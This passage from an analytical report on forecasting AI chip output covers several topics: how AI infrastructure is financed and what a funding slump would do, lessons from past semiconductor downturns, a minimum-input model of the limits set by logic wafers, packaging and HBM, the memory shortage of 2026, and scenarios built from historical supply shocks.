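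A rough projection shows how much outside money the trend would need. Suppose capital spending and operating cash flow both come to $730 billion in 2026 and keep growing at 70% and 23%:

| Year | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.24 trillion | $0.90 trillion | $0.34 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.11 trillion | $1.10 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.59 trillion | $1.36 trillion | $2.23 trillion |

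Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, the borrowers that rating agencies consider safest. Another year of borrowing on that scale would nearly cover the gap in 2027. The gap in 2029 would be about seven times as large, or more than half of what all investment-grade companies are raising from bonds in 2026.

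Companies can also fill the gap by selling shares, as Alphabet has done to raise $85 billion, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Operating cash flow could also grow faster than 23% once new data centers start earning money. A forecast of steady growth to 2029 depends on that happening, or on investors continuing to wait for it.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The Bank puts the large cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, and thinks these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It presents this as a risk, and expects AI companies to need still more financing in 2027.

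### When suppliers guarantee their customers' debts

Some AI developers could not borrow this much on their own, so their suppliers help. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's case. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with that protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who also get repaid last, required 8.5%. Google gives similar support for the rent on five data centers, which their developers are building with $15.2 billion of loans.

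Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of leading developers' computing power in the near term. The loans are good evidence that investors were willing to lend in 2026, some even without Broadcom's guarantee. They are less informative about a slump, when lenders' protection would be weakest. If Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had fallen, Broadcom would owe money just as its own sales were falling. The chips serving as collateral would also lose value because other developers would be cutting back.

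This lending ultimately depends on what customers pay for AI, which has grown rapidly so far. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Spending on computing power has kept pace, growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

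Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. That was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. About $5 billion of it went to short-term capacity, which cost far more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. A developer can avoid those high prices by committing years ahead, but then it has to pay even if its customers leave.

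Anthropic has made very large commitments of this kind. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it disclosed plans to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). Much of its revenue comes from pay-as-you-go customers without long-term contracts.

The $448 billion in commitments comes to about $105 billion a year. If spending stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $180 billion a year in revenue, roughly 2.7 times its rate in the third quarter. That looks achievable for a company whose quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. But if revenue stopped growing now, the commitments would cost about one and a half times the company's revenue.

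### How a fall in funding would reach the chips

If investors stopped making new AI loans in January 2027, little would change at first, because they have already promised money for many projects. The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips, for example, pays out in about 16 stages over just over a year. But within a quarter or two, cloud companies would postpone data centers and cancel any chip orders their contracts let them cancel.

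Shipments would fall later, in the second half of 2027. An advanced wafer takes three to four months to process, and packaging and testing take several more weeks, so chips already in production would keep reaching buyers through the summer. Buyers can take up to about three months to install new chips, so additions to the computing power in use would fall a little later still.

TSMC and the memory makers would also buy fewer tools. Tool purchases fall more steeply than chip sales because manufacturers buy many of their tools to expand. A manufacturer that replaces 10% of its tools and adds another 30% each year would cut its purchases by three-quarters if it stopped expanding, even though its output would not fall. Many tools take a year or more from order to delivery, so the steepest drop in deliveries would probably come in 2028.

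New generations of chips and manufacturing processes would be the last to be delayed. Development takes years, so most of those due in 2027 and 2028 would still arrive roughly on time. Delays would appear from about 2029, and funding might have recovered by then. A forecaster should therefore lower the forecast for shipments early in such a slump, but has little reason to lower the forecast for performance per chip in the first year.

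### What happened in earlier slumps

Three of the chip industry's past slumps show how far this chain of effects tends to go. The sales figures come from two trade groups, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics for chips and SEMI for factory equipment.

| Slump | Chip sales | Factory equipment sales | New generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Down 32% in 2001 | Down nearly 60% from 2000 to 2002 | Intel's 130 nm process in 2001, 90 nm in 2003 |
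| 2008–09 | Down 11% from 2007 to 2009 | Down 63% from 2007 to 2009 | Intel's 45 nm process in 2007, 32 nm in 2009 |
| 2022–23 | Memory down 40% from 2021 to 2023 | Down 1% in 2023 (all chips) | SK Hynix's HBM3 in 2022, HBM3E in 2024 |

In 2001, after the internet and telecom boom ended, Intel's revenue fell by about a fifth, but its research spending fell by only about 3%. Its capital spending dropped by half over the next two years, yet it still brought out a new manufacturing process every two years. The telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel had lent money to their customers during the boom. When those customers failed, the two companies lost both the loans and the sales. Broadcom could face the same losses if AI developers failed.

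The 2008–09 slump hit equipment makers hardest, but it was short. Equipment sales more than doubled in 2010. TSMC raised its capital spending in 2009, while demand was still weak, and roughly doubled it the next year. But the German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, which ended its research.

The 2022–23 slump was mostly in memory. Micron's revenue fell by half in its 2023 financial year, and the company cut capital spending by about 40% but kept research spending level. SK Hynix cut its investment by more than half but still started volume production of HBM3E, the next version of the memory that AI chips need, in 2024. Equipment sales across the industry barely fell, partly because Chinese companies were buying heavily.

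In all three slumps, the companies protected research and cut spending on factories. This suggests that a slump of a year or two reduces future shipments much more than it slows improvement. The evidence is limited because launch dates don't show how much each generation improved or how many customers could get it, and because leading-edge manufacturers depended less on a single kind of customer then than TSMC does now.

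### Why a slump might do less harm

A slump can even raise performance per dollar for a while, because sellers cut prices. Micron's prices for ordinary memory roughly halved in 2023, so a dollar bought about twice as much. Nvidia also has a lot of room to cut prices. It keeps around 75% of its revenue after production costs, so it could halve prices, doubling performance per dollar, and still keep about half of the reduced revenue.

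Halving the price becomes a problem if the number of chips sold also halves. Of every $100 in revenue today, $25 pays for production and about $10 for research. If price and volume both halve, revenue falls to $25 and production costs fall to $12.50, leaving $12.50, which barely covers the old research budget. Existing chips would be cheaper for buyers, but Nvidia would have almost nothing left for its other costs and might well slow down work on new chips.

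Long-term contracts spread a fall in demand over time, and some customers now help pay for the factories that supply them. But a contract gives a supplier little protection if the customer can't pay, and a supplier may accept a smaller order rather than sue its largest buyer.

Governments can also keep factory projects going. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies. TSMC alone invested about that much in 2025, so subsidies on this scale could save individual factories but could not replace private investment across the industry. They also don't bring customers to a finished factory.

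### Whether more production lowers costs

The lasting harm from a slump depends partly on whether production itself makes chips cheaper, as Wright's law implies. Ordinary sales data are not enough to tell, because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Costs would therefore fall as cumulative output rose even if companies learned nothing from production.

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American production in the Second World War to get around the problem. The government ordered aircraft, ships and other equipment to fight the war, whatever they cost, so lower prices were not the main reason output rose. Output also changed abruptly, which made it easier to separate the effect of experience from that of steady progress over time. Each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

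A forecaster can apply the same split to the earlier example of chip shipments that halve for three years, in which performance per dollar improved 3.3-fold under Moore's law and 1.3-fold under Wright's law. If time and experience each account for half of the trend, the factor is about 2.1:

1.49^(3/2) × 1.9^(0.435/2) ≈ 2.1

The first term is half of the 49% yearly trend over three years, and the second is half of the Wright's law exponent applied to the 1.9-fold growth in cumulative output. This is a sensible middle case, but the even split comes from wartime data on ship and aircraft assembly. Those data mainly show what happens when orders surge, and chips depend much more on research than ships and aircraft did.

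Some researchers add research spending to the model as a separate cause of lower costs. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes this two-factor approach for energy technologies and notes that forecasters mostly use one factor because they lack the data for two. Research spending would matter in a chip slump, since the past three slumps suggest that it falls much less than sales.

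### Checking a demand forecast

The first check is how much money the forecast requires in its final year. At 77% annual growth, the $730 billion that the four companies are investing in 2026 becomes about $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so the four companies would be investing between 3% and 4% of world output. Epoch AI thinks that sustained fourfold growth in computing power, which would require spending to more than double every year, is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A forecaster who relies on AI speeding up the economy that much should state that assumption.

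A few other checks are worth running:

- Count each dollar once. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and Anthropic plans to spend $895 billion, but some of Anthropic's money will pay for capacity that Alphabet is itself buying. Adding the two figures would overstate demand.
- Recalculate with slower revenue growth, including none at all, and see which companies could still meet their commitments. Lower the borrowing in the same calculation, since investors lend against expected revenue.
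- Compare earlier forecasts with what happened. Epoch AI's February forecast for first-quarter capital spending was $155.1 billion, and the result was $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Forecasts for the whole year did much worse. Wall Street's average estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, as The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* reports. Both comparisons come from a boom, so they can't show how well anyone would predict its end.
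- Watch what it costs to rent a chip. Epoch AI put the increase at about 30% in the first months of 2026, which is strong evidence that demand exceeded supply. If rental prices fell while shipments kept growing, that would be an early signpost of weakening demand, though better chips also push down the price of renting old ones.

A demand forecast is probably too optimistic if it counts announced data centers as chip orders, or assumes that every order placed during a shortage will become a purchase. Customers who fear a shortage often order more than they need and cancel the excess when supply improves. Revenue may also grow more slowly than usage because the price per token can fall, so it may not match the growth of about tenfold a year that Epoch AI's brief gave for token demand.

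Lower spending does not always mean lower demand, either. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a forecaster who took the cut as a sign of weak demand would have been wrong.

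## Finding the input that limits chip output

Buyers may be willing and able to pay for more chips than factories can make. Each AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. The scarcest was packaging in early 2025 and memory by late 2026, when the most advanced processors were nearly as scarce.

### The minimum-input model

For each input, a forecaster divides the capacity available for AI by the amount that one finished chip needs. The smallest result is the number of chips that manufacturers can make:

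chips = min(Aᵢ / rᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the capacity of input i available for AI chips in a given period, and rᵢ is the amount used per finished chip, including losses to defects.

A chip like Nvidia's B300 has two processor dies and 288 GB of HBM. Suppose a silicon wafer has room for 60 dies, enough for 30 chips. If 70% of the dies work and 96% of packages survive assembly, each wafer yields about 20 finished chips (30 × 0.7 × 0.96). A packaging wafer holds 16 packages, of which about 15 survive. A failed package ruins the memory inside it, so each finished chip uses an average of 300 GB of HBM (288 / 0.96). The capacities in this table are invented but roughly match the scale of 2025.

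| Input | Available for AI in a year | Needed per finished chip | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 500,000 | 1/20 of a wafer | 10 million |
| Packaging wafers | 600,000 | 1/15 of a wafer | 9 million |
| HBM | 2.4 billion GB | 300 GB | 8 million |

Output is 8 million chips, because HBM runs out first. If TSMC adds 50% more packaging capacity, output stays at 8 million. If the memory makers add 50% more HBM instead, there is enough for 12 million chips, but packaging limits output to 9 million. With both expansions, output reaches 10 million, a 25% increase, and logic becomes the limit.

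Designers can also raise output by reducing the memory each chip needs. With 192 GB per chip, the original HBM supply would be enough for 12 million chips, and output would rise to 9 million without any new factory. If only 86% of packages survived manufacturing, all three limits would fall by a tenth, and output with the original memory per chip would drop to about 7.2 million.

When shipments are measured in H100-equivalents, the useful figure for each input is the amount needed per H100-equivalent. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A B300 has 288 GB and about 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so it uses about 115 GB per H100-equivalent. The move from the H100 to the B300 therefore raised the memory needed for the same peak 8-bit computing power by about 44%.

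### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the dataset behind its components explorer, estimates the inputs used to make AI chips from the number of chips sold. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chip sales and shifts them earlier, since factories finish the processors about 10 weeks before a chip is sold and begin packaging about 8 weeks before. It then adds chips that companies had made but not sold, including the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia was left with when the United States restricted their export in April 2025. To find the share of each input that these chips use, it multiplies the number of chips by the amount each one needs and divides the total by an estimate of world supply.

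The supply estimates vary in quality. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's published revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3 nm process, which at $20,000 a wafer comes to about 400,000 wafers. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures. It measures HBM in dollars, using suppliers' revenue and Micron's estimates of the total market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025).

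| Quarter | Four designers' share of packaging | Their share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging constraints eased because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025, while memory tightened as chips such as the B300 needed more of it. Part of the jump in the HBM share in early 2025 came from American export controls. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the controls cut them off at the end of 2024, and much of the supply they had been buying went to the four designers instead.

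The yearly totals are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend on assumptions about timing and inventory. In many of Epoch AI's simulations, the four designers use more packaging in the first quarter of 2025 than existed. Outside estimates mostly support the yearly totals. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The two estimates differ more for Google's chips in 2025, at 81,000 and 96,000 respectively.

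Suppliers' statements show that packaging and HBM were bottlenecks. TSMC said repeatedly that its packaging was sold out through 2025, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for that year. A high share alone would not prove this, because buyers might be using nearly all of an input that suppliers could easily make more of.

### Why the packaging shares differ

Epoch AI has also put the four designers' share of packaging in 2025 at over 90%, while its introduction to the explorer gives 80–85%. The two figures seem to cover different periods. The 80–85% figure fits the last three quarters of 2025, after TSMC had expanded. For the whole calendar year, the explorer gives about 87%. The figure of over 90% covers twelve months starting about eight weeks before the calendar year, so it includes the end of 2024, when capacity was tight, and leaves out the final weeks of 2025, when capacity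 was largest.

That shift lowers the supply estimate to between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers. The explorer's shares imply about 645,000 for calendar 2025, of which the four designers used about 560,000. Dividing 560,000 by the smaller supply gives 90% to 97%, so the choice of window is enough to explain the gap. The two calculations also treat unsold inventory differently, which may widen or narrow the gap. The late-2025 quarters are the better starting point for a forecast of 2026.

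### What the components cost

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Within that total, spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, on packaging from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion, and on logic from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component cost rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Uncertainty in memory's cost gives ranges of 48–56% and 60–67%, so the increase is probably real. The ranges would overlap only if the cost estimates for every other component were also wrong, in the opposite direction.

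Cost shares are a poor guide to which input limits output. Logic dies made up only 13% of component cost at the end of 2025, but a chip without one is useless. Cost shares are more useful for estimating how much a buyer could afford to pay. Nvidia spends about $25 of every $100 in revenue on production. Even if components made up all of that, doubling the price of memory would add only about $16, and Nvidia would still keep $59, whereas few phone makers could absorb such an increase.

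### Why AI could outbid phones for processors

The ability to pay mattered most for logic. In 2025, the four designers used only about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, and phones, PCs and other products used most of the rest. The factories were busy, but an AI company could get more wafers without waiting for a new factory by outbidding the makers of those products. For packaging and HBM, AI companies were bidding mostly against each other.

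When supply is fixed, a group of buyers can increase its purchases by outbidding others only until it holds the entire supply. A group that starts with 10% of the supply can increase its purchases tenfold, one with 50% can double them, and one with 86% can increase them by just 16%.

AI is approaching that limit at 3 nm. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are moving their chips to this process in 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take about 86% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's 10% isn't comparable because it also counts 5 nm wafers. The 3 nm figure is the relevant one for new chips, since a chip designed for 3 nm can't be made on 5 nm wafers.

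In March 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* ranked 3 nm wafers among the biggest constraints, ahead of packaging and data-center power. In October, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

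Some customers have considered Samsung and Intel instead, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). But designing a complex chip for a new process takes two to three years, and bringing it into volume production takes another one or two, according to Wei in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*. A company that decided to switch today would probably get few chips from the new supplier before 2029.

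### The memory shortage of 2026

On an earnings call in October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that the memory shortage would last through 2030. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Managers said on the call that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. They considered its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out until 2029, counting orders still under negotiation (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

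AI companies now use nearly all HBM, but they can still draw memory away from phones and PCs, because HBM is made of stacked DRAM and memory makers can shift production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so this shift has made ordinary memory scarce. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, puts the contract price of one common DRAM chip at $48 in September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier.

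A rough calculation shows how far this exchange could go. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50% between 2026 and 2028. Suppose HBM now takes 20 of every 100 DRAM wafers, each wafer continues to yield the same amount of HBM, and each unit of computing power continues to need the same amount.

| How HBM's wafers change by 2028 | HBM wafers | Wafers for everything else | Growth in HBM per year |
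|---|---|---|---|
| HBM keeps its 20% share | 30 | 120 | 1.22-fold |
| HBM gets all the new capacity | 70 | 80 | 1.87-fold |
| HBM grows with recent chip shipments | 125 | 25 | 2.5-fold |

To keep up with recent growth in shipments, HBM would have to take more than two-thirds of the wafers that phones, PCs and ordinary servers use now. AI data centers also need ordinary DRAM, so some of the diverted wafers would come from their own supply. The estimate assumes that HBM starts with a 20% share, and denser memory would reduce the number of wafers needed. Still, 2.5-fold annual growth in shipments through 2028 looks hard to achieve unless chips use less memory per unit of computing power.

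SK Hynix said on its call that some customers are moving from 12-layer to 8-layer memory stacks so that they can build more chips from the same supply. Larger memory dies will make up for much of the lost capacity per stack. Where chips still end up with less memory, a count in H100-equivalents will overstate the gain, because these chips have the same peak computing speed but may achieve less of it in use.

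### Packaging, tools and electricity in late 2026

Packaging is no longer the tightest input, but it still leaves little room for growth. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described it as still tight in July. Analyst estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. At the midpoints, average capacity is about 58% higher in 2026 than in 2025. For shipments to grow 2.5-fold, each packaging wafer would also have to carry about 58% more computing power (2.5 / 1.58 ≈ 1.58).

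Larger packages don't help much with that, because fewer of them fit on a wafer. The gain has to come mostly from better processors or from other packaging companies. TSMC sends some packaging work to outside firms, so its own capacity understates the total.

New factories of every kind need tools. TSMC's finance chief said in October that equipment was in short supply and that the company was booking it well ahead, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's lithography machines. That might move SK Hynix up the queue, but the industry's queue would not get shorter unless toolmakers also expanded.

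The second stage of the calculation covers electricity and buildings, which limit how many chips buyers can put to use. Suppose each of the 8 million chips in the first example needs 2 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, for a total of 16 GW. If buyers have only 12 GW of new data-center capacity ready, 2 million chips have to wait in storage or replace older ones. Shipments that year would still be 8 million, but a forecast of training compute that counted all of them would be too high. If the delay lasted, buyers would cut their orders.

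It is harder to judge how close power is to becoming the limit. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei saying in January that a cloud company had told him it planned its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. By October, TSMC was sending its own staff to check construction and power at American data centers, and Wei called the results good. But investors worried that month about continuing construction delays, and Microsoft's cut in planned spending shows that late capacity can already hold back a large buyer. For now, power probably limits particular companies and sites, while chips limit the industry as a whole.

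### How long new capacity takes

| Capacity | Faster ways to add some | Time for a new plant or site |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm | 2–3 years to build, then 1–2 to reach full output |
| Packaging | Outside packaging firms | TSMC nearly doubled its capacity in one year |
| HBM | Switching lines from ordinary DRAM; fewer layers per stack | More than 3 years |
| Chipmaking tools | Paying for priority | Often a year or more from order to delivery |
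| Electricity | On-site generators | One cloud company planned 5–6 years ahead |

The logic figures are Wei's, as quoted by SemiWiki. *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다* (박, 2026) attributes the HBM figure to Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights. Large data centers usually take a year or more to build, and a new grid connection can take several years.

Given these times, companies had to start building a plant by about 2024 for it to add much output in 2027. TSMC expects 3 nm production to begin at a new plant in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter. Another plant in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. Since a plant takes one or two years to reach full output, most of the extra wafers will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

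### Prolonged shortage or later glut

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end range from 2028 to after 2030. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fear that record spending on data centers will end in oversupply. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, expects the worst shortages to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. Harvard professor Willy Shih expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that memory booms have always ended when the new supply arrived.

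Several of these forecasters would gain if people believed them. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its third-quarter revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Customers who expect a shortage until 2030 are more likely to sign the five-year contracts it offers, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-year. Team Group also profits from rising prices. Kim warned of a long shortage at a seminar in South Korea's parliament held to support the country's chip projects.

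A company's forecast can still be right when the company benefits from people believing it. SK Hynix sees its customers' orders, and it is raising its investment from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion in 2026. TSMC has more reason to be cautious, because it would be left with empty factories if demand fell short, and Wei said in January that careless investment would be a disaster. TSMC's decision to build nearly 20 plants at once is therefore stronger evidence of expected demand than a memory maker's forecast of high prices. It could also lead to overcapacity if the demand doesn't come.

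Orders can overstate how scarce an input is. If every buyer expected to receive half of what it ordered, and so ordered double, orders would be twice supply even though supply exactly met buyers' needs. SK Hynix takes deposits on its long-term contracts, which discourages this, but Counterpoint Research still warns of double ordering for servers.

Suppose demand is 200 units for every 100 units of supply, as SK Hynix implies, and supply grows to 150 by 2028. Demand would then have to fall by a quarter to end the shortage. But if 50 of the 200 are duplicate orders, supply would catch up in 2028 even if demand didn't fall. In either case, the shortage would last longer if demand kept growing.

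The forecast that the memory shortage will last through 2027 is well supported, because hardly any new plant can reach full output before then and only a sharp fall in demand would end the shortage early. The claim that it will last until 2030 is much weaker, since it depends on a supplier's forecast of several more years of rapid growth. For 2028 and 2029, a forecaster should calculate chip output both with and without a memory shortage. Even a memory glut would not necessarily make AI chips plentiful, because 3 nm wafers or electricity could become the limit.

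### Common errors

- Counting announced capacity. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory plants in southwestern South Korea, but the government's target for preparing the industrial site alone is up to five years. A forecast for 2027 to 2029 should count none of their output.
- Adding or averaging inputs that manufacturers must combine. If logic and packaging each grow 50% and memory grows 20%, the average is 40%. Output grows only 20% if memory is the limit, and a forecaster who used the average would expect a sixth more chips than factories could make.
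- Treating today's bottleneck as permanent. In early 2025, packaging capacity was a good guide to chip output, and within a year memory was a better one. The minimum has to be calculated separately for each year of the forecast, with that year's chip designs as well as its capacities.
- Using an input's total capacity in place of the part available for AI. TSMC's new 3 nm plants will also serve phones and PCs, and if AI already has most of the 3 nm wafers, the forecaster needs to know how little the other buyers will accept.

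## Building scenarios from past supply shocks

A capacity forecast assumes chip factories keep running. Fires, floods, earthquakes and wars have stopped some of them before, and records of those events help a forecaster choose numbers for a scenario. The records are a good guide to short interruptions but a poor one to the loss of Taiwan's factories, which would be far larger than any disruption the chip industry has experienced.

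### From an event to yearly shipments

A scenario takes four numbers from an event: the share of output lost, how long the full loss lasts, how long recovery takes, and how fast output grows afterward. If output drops by a share s for d months and then climbs back in a straight line over r months, the loss in months of normal production is

lost output = s × (d + r/2)

Suppose plants that make 40% of the world's supply stop for two months, then recover steadily over the next four. The loss is 0.4 × (2 + 4/2) = 1.6 months of world production, or 13% of a year's output. If the plants stop at the start of November, half of that loss falls in the next calendar year.

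Growth after the recovery matters more over several years. Suppose shipments have been growing 2.5-fold a year, then stay flat for a year. If they catch up with the old path, they reach 15.6 times the starting level by the third year. If they don't catch up, they reach 6.25 times that level if 2.5-fold annual growth resumes, or 2.25 times if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who writes that output "recovers" could mean any of these outcomes.

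Downtime can badly understate lost production, because chips spend months in the factory and an interruption can ruin all the wafers in process. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on weak points in chip production, describes a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba flash-memory plant in December 2010. The plant was back in full operation within two days, about 2% of a quarter, but its production for the quarter fell by 20%. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at another plant reduced the world's flash-memory output that quarter by an estimated 16%.

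### Six shocks compared

| Shock | What it hit | Effect on output | Effect on price | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 explosion, Sumitomo Chemical, Japan | 50–60% of the world's resin for chip packages | No visible fall; world chip sales grew 29% that year | Spot price of memory about doubled | Plant restarted after about four months |
| 1999 earthquake, Taiwan | Chip plants in Hsinchu, which lost power for days | Days of production lost, plus ruined wafers | Spot price of memory jumped | Most plants near normal within weeks |
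| 2011 floods, Thailand | Much of a cluster that assembled 40% of hard drives | Shipments down 29% in the next quarter | Average drive price up 29% | About a year for output, two or more for prices |
| 2013 fire, SK Hynix, China | A plant making almost a sixth of the world's DRAM | Partial production within days, full production after months | DRAM prices rose | Several months |
| 2020–22 chip shortage | Supply of many chips, as demand surged | Chip sales rose 26% in 2021, but carmakers built millions fewer cars | TSMC raised some prices by up to 20% | About two years |
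| 2024 earthquake, Taiwan | TSMC's production tools, for hours or days | TSMC still beat its revenue forecast for the quarter | Little visible effect | Over 70% of tools running within 10 hours |

Prices are a poor measure of lost output. After the 1993 explosion at Sumitomo's resin factory, distributors quoted $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33 a week earlier, according to Tech Monitor. But other resin makers had spare capacity, and big computer manufacturers held large inventories. The Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993) reported that Sumitomo had a month's stock of resin. The paper's later *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* attributed the price rise to anticipation of a shortage.

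Buyers also seem to have ordered extra chips. The American industry's ratio of new orders to shipments fell from 1.12 in July to 1.00 by October, and its trade association suspected that worry about resin had inflated the summer figures. Memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995, but a shortage was already developing before the explosion. A forecaster who blamed the explosion for the whole shortage would greatly overestimate the damage from losing a resin plant.

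Spare capacity at other sites also helped in 2013. The burned factory in Wuxi made half of SK Hynix's DRAM, and the company's only other DRAM site was in South Korea, according to IndustryWeek. TrendForce's *Fire accident at SK Hynix fab causes DRAM price hike* (2013) recorded the effect on buyers. SK Hynix still made a record profit that year because it earned more on the chips it could sell.

In the 2020–22 shortage, by contrast, factories produced more chips than ever, but people working from home bought more electronics, and carmakers that had canceled orders in 2020 could not get back their places in the production queue. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at the Japanese chip maker Renesas then stopped several plants within weeks of each other. A scenario based on this shortage would have total output rising, but too slowly to meet demand.

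### The Thai floods

In October 2011, floodwater reached 1.8 meters at a Western Digital hard-drive plant in Thailand and stayed for more than a month. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* describes how the company sent divers to retrieve machines before the water receded. Workers took the machines apart, cleaned them and restored about 80% of the damaged equipment. The plant produced its first drive 46 days after the flood and was back at normal capacity a couple of months later. Many suppliers had built nearby to save on inventory and transport, so the flood stopped them too.

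Manufacturers shipped 174 million hard drives in the third quarter of 2011. Shipments were 29.1% below that level in the fourth quarter and 16.6% below it in the first quarter of 2012, according to CDRinfo. If shipments had stayed at the third-quarter level, manufacturers would have shipped about 80 million more drives over those six months, equal to 11% of a year's supply. Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012) reported a June 2012 forecast by the research firm IHS, which expected output to recover fully by the third quarter but prices to stay above their pre-flood level until 2014. Output did recover by September 2012.

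Prices rose much more for some buyers than for others. One 2-terabyte drive went from $70 to $245 online in less than a month, while the average price of all drives rose from $51 to $66. Computer makers that bought drives in bulk were less exposed to online prices. A forecaster who took the online price as typical would have overestimated the average percentage rise about ninefold.

Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives* records what the online backup company, a large buyer, paid for drives. The price rose from 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 to as much as 6.4 cents during the shortage, and returned to 4.4 cents only in September 2013. The company spent $2.31 million on drives in those two years. It would have spent $1.78 million if prices had kept falling at the old rate, and $2.92 million if it had kept buying the same model. It avoided more than half of the extra cost by switching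 brands and by buying cheaper external drives and removing them from their cases.

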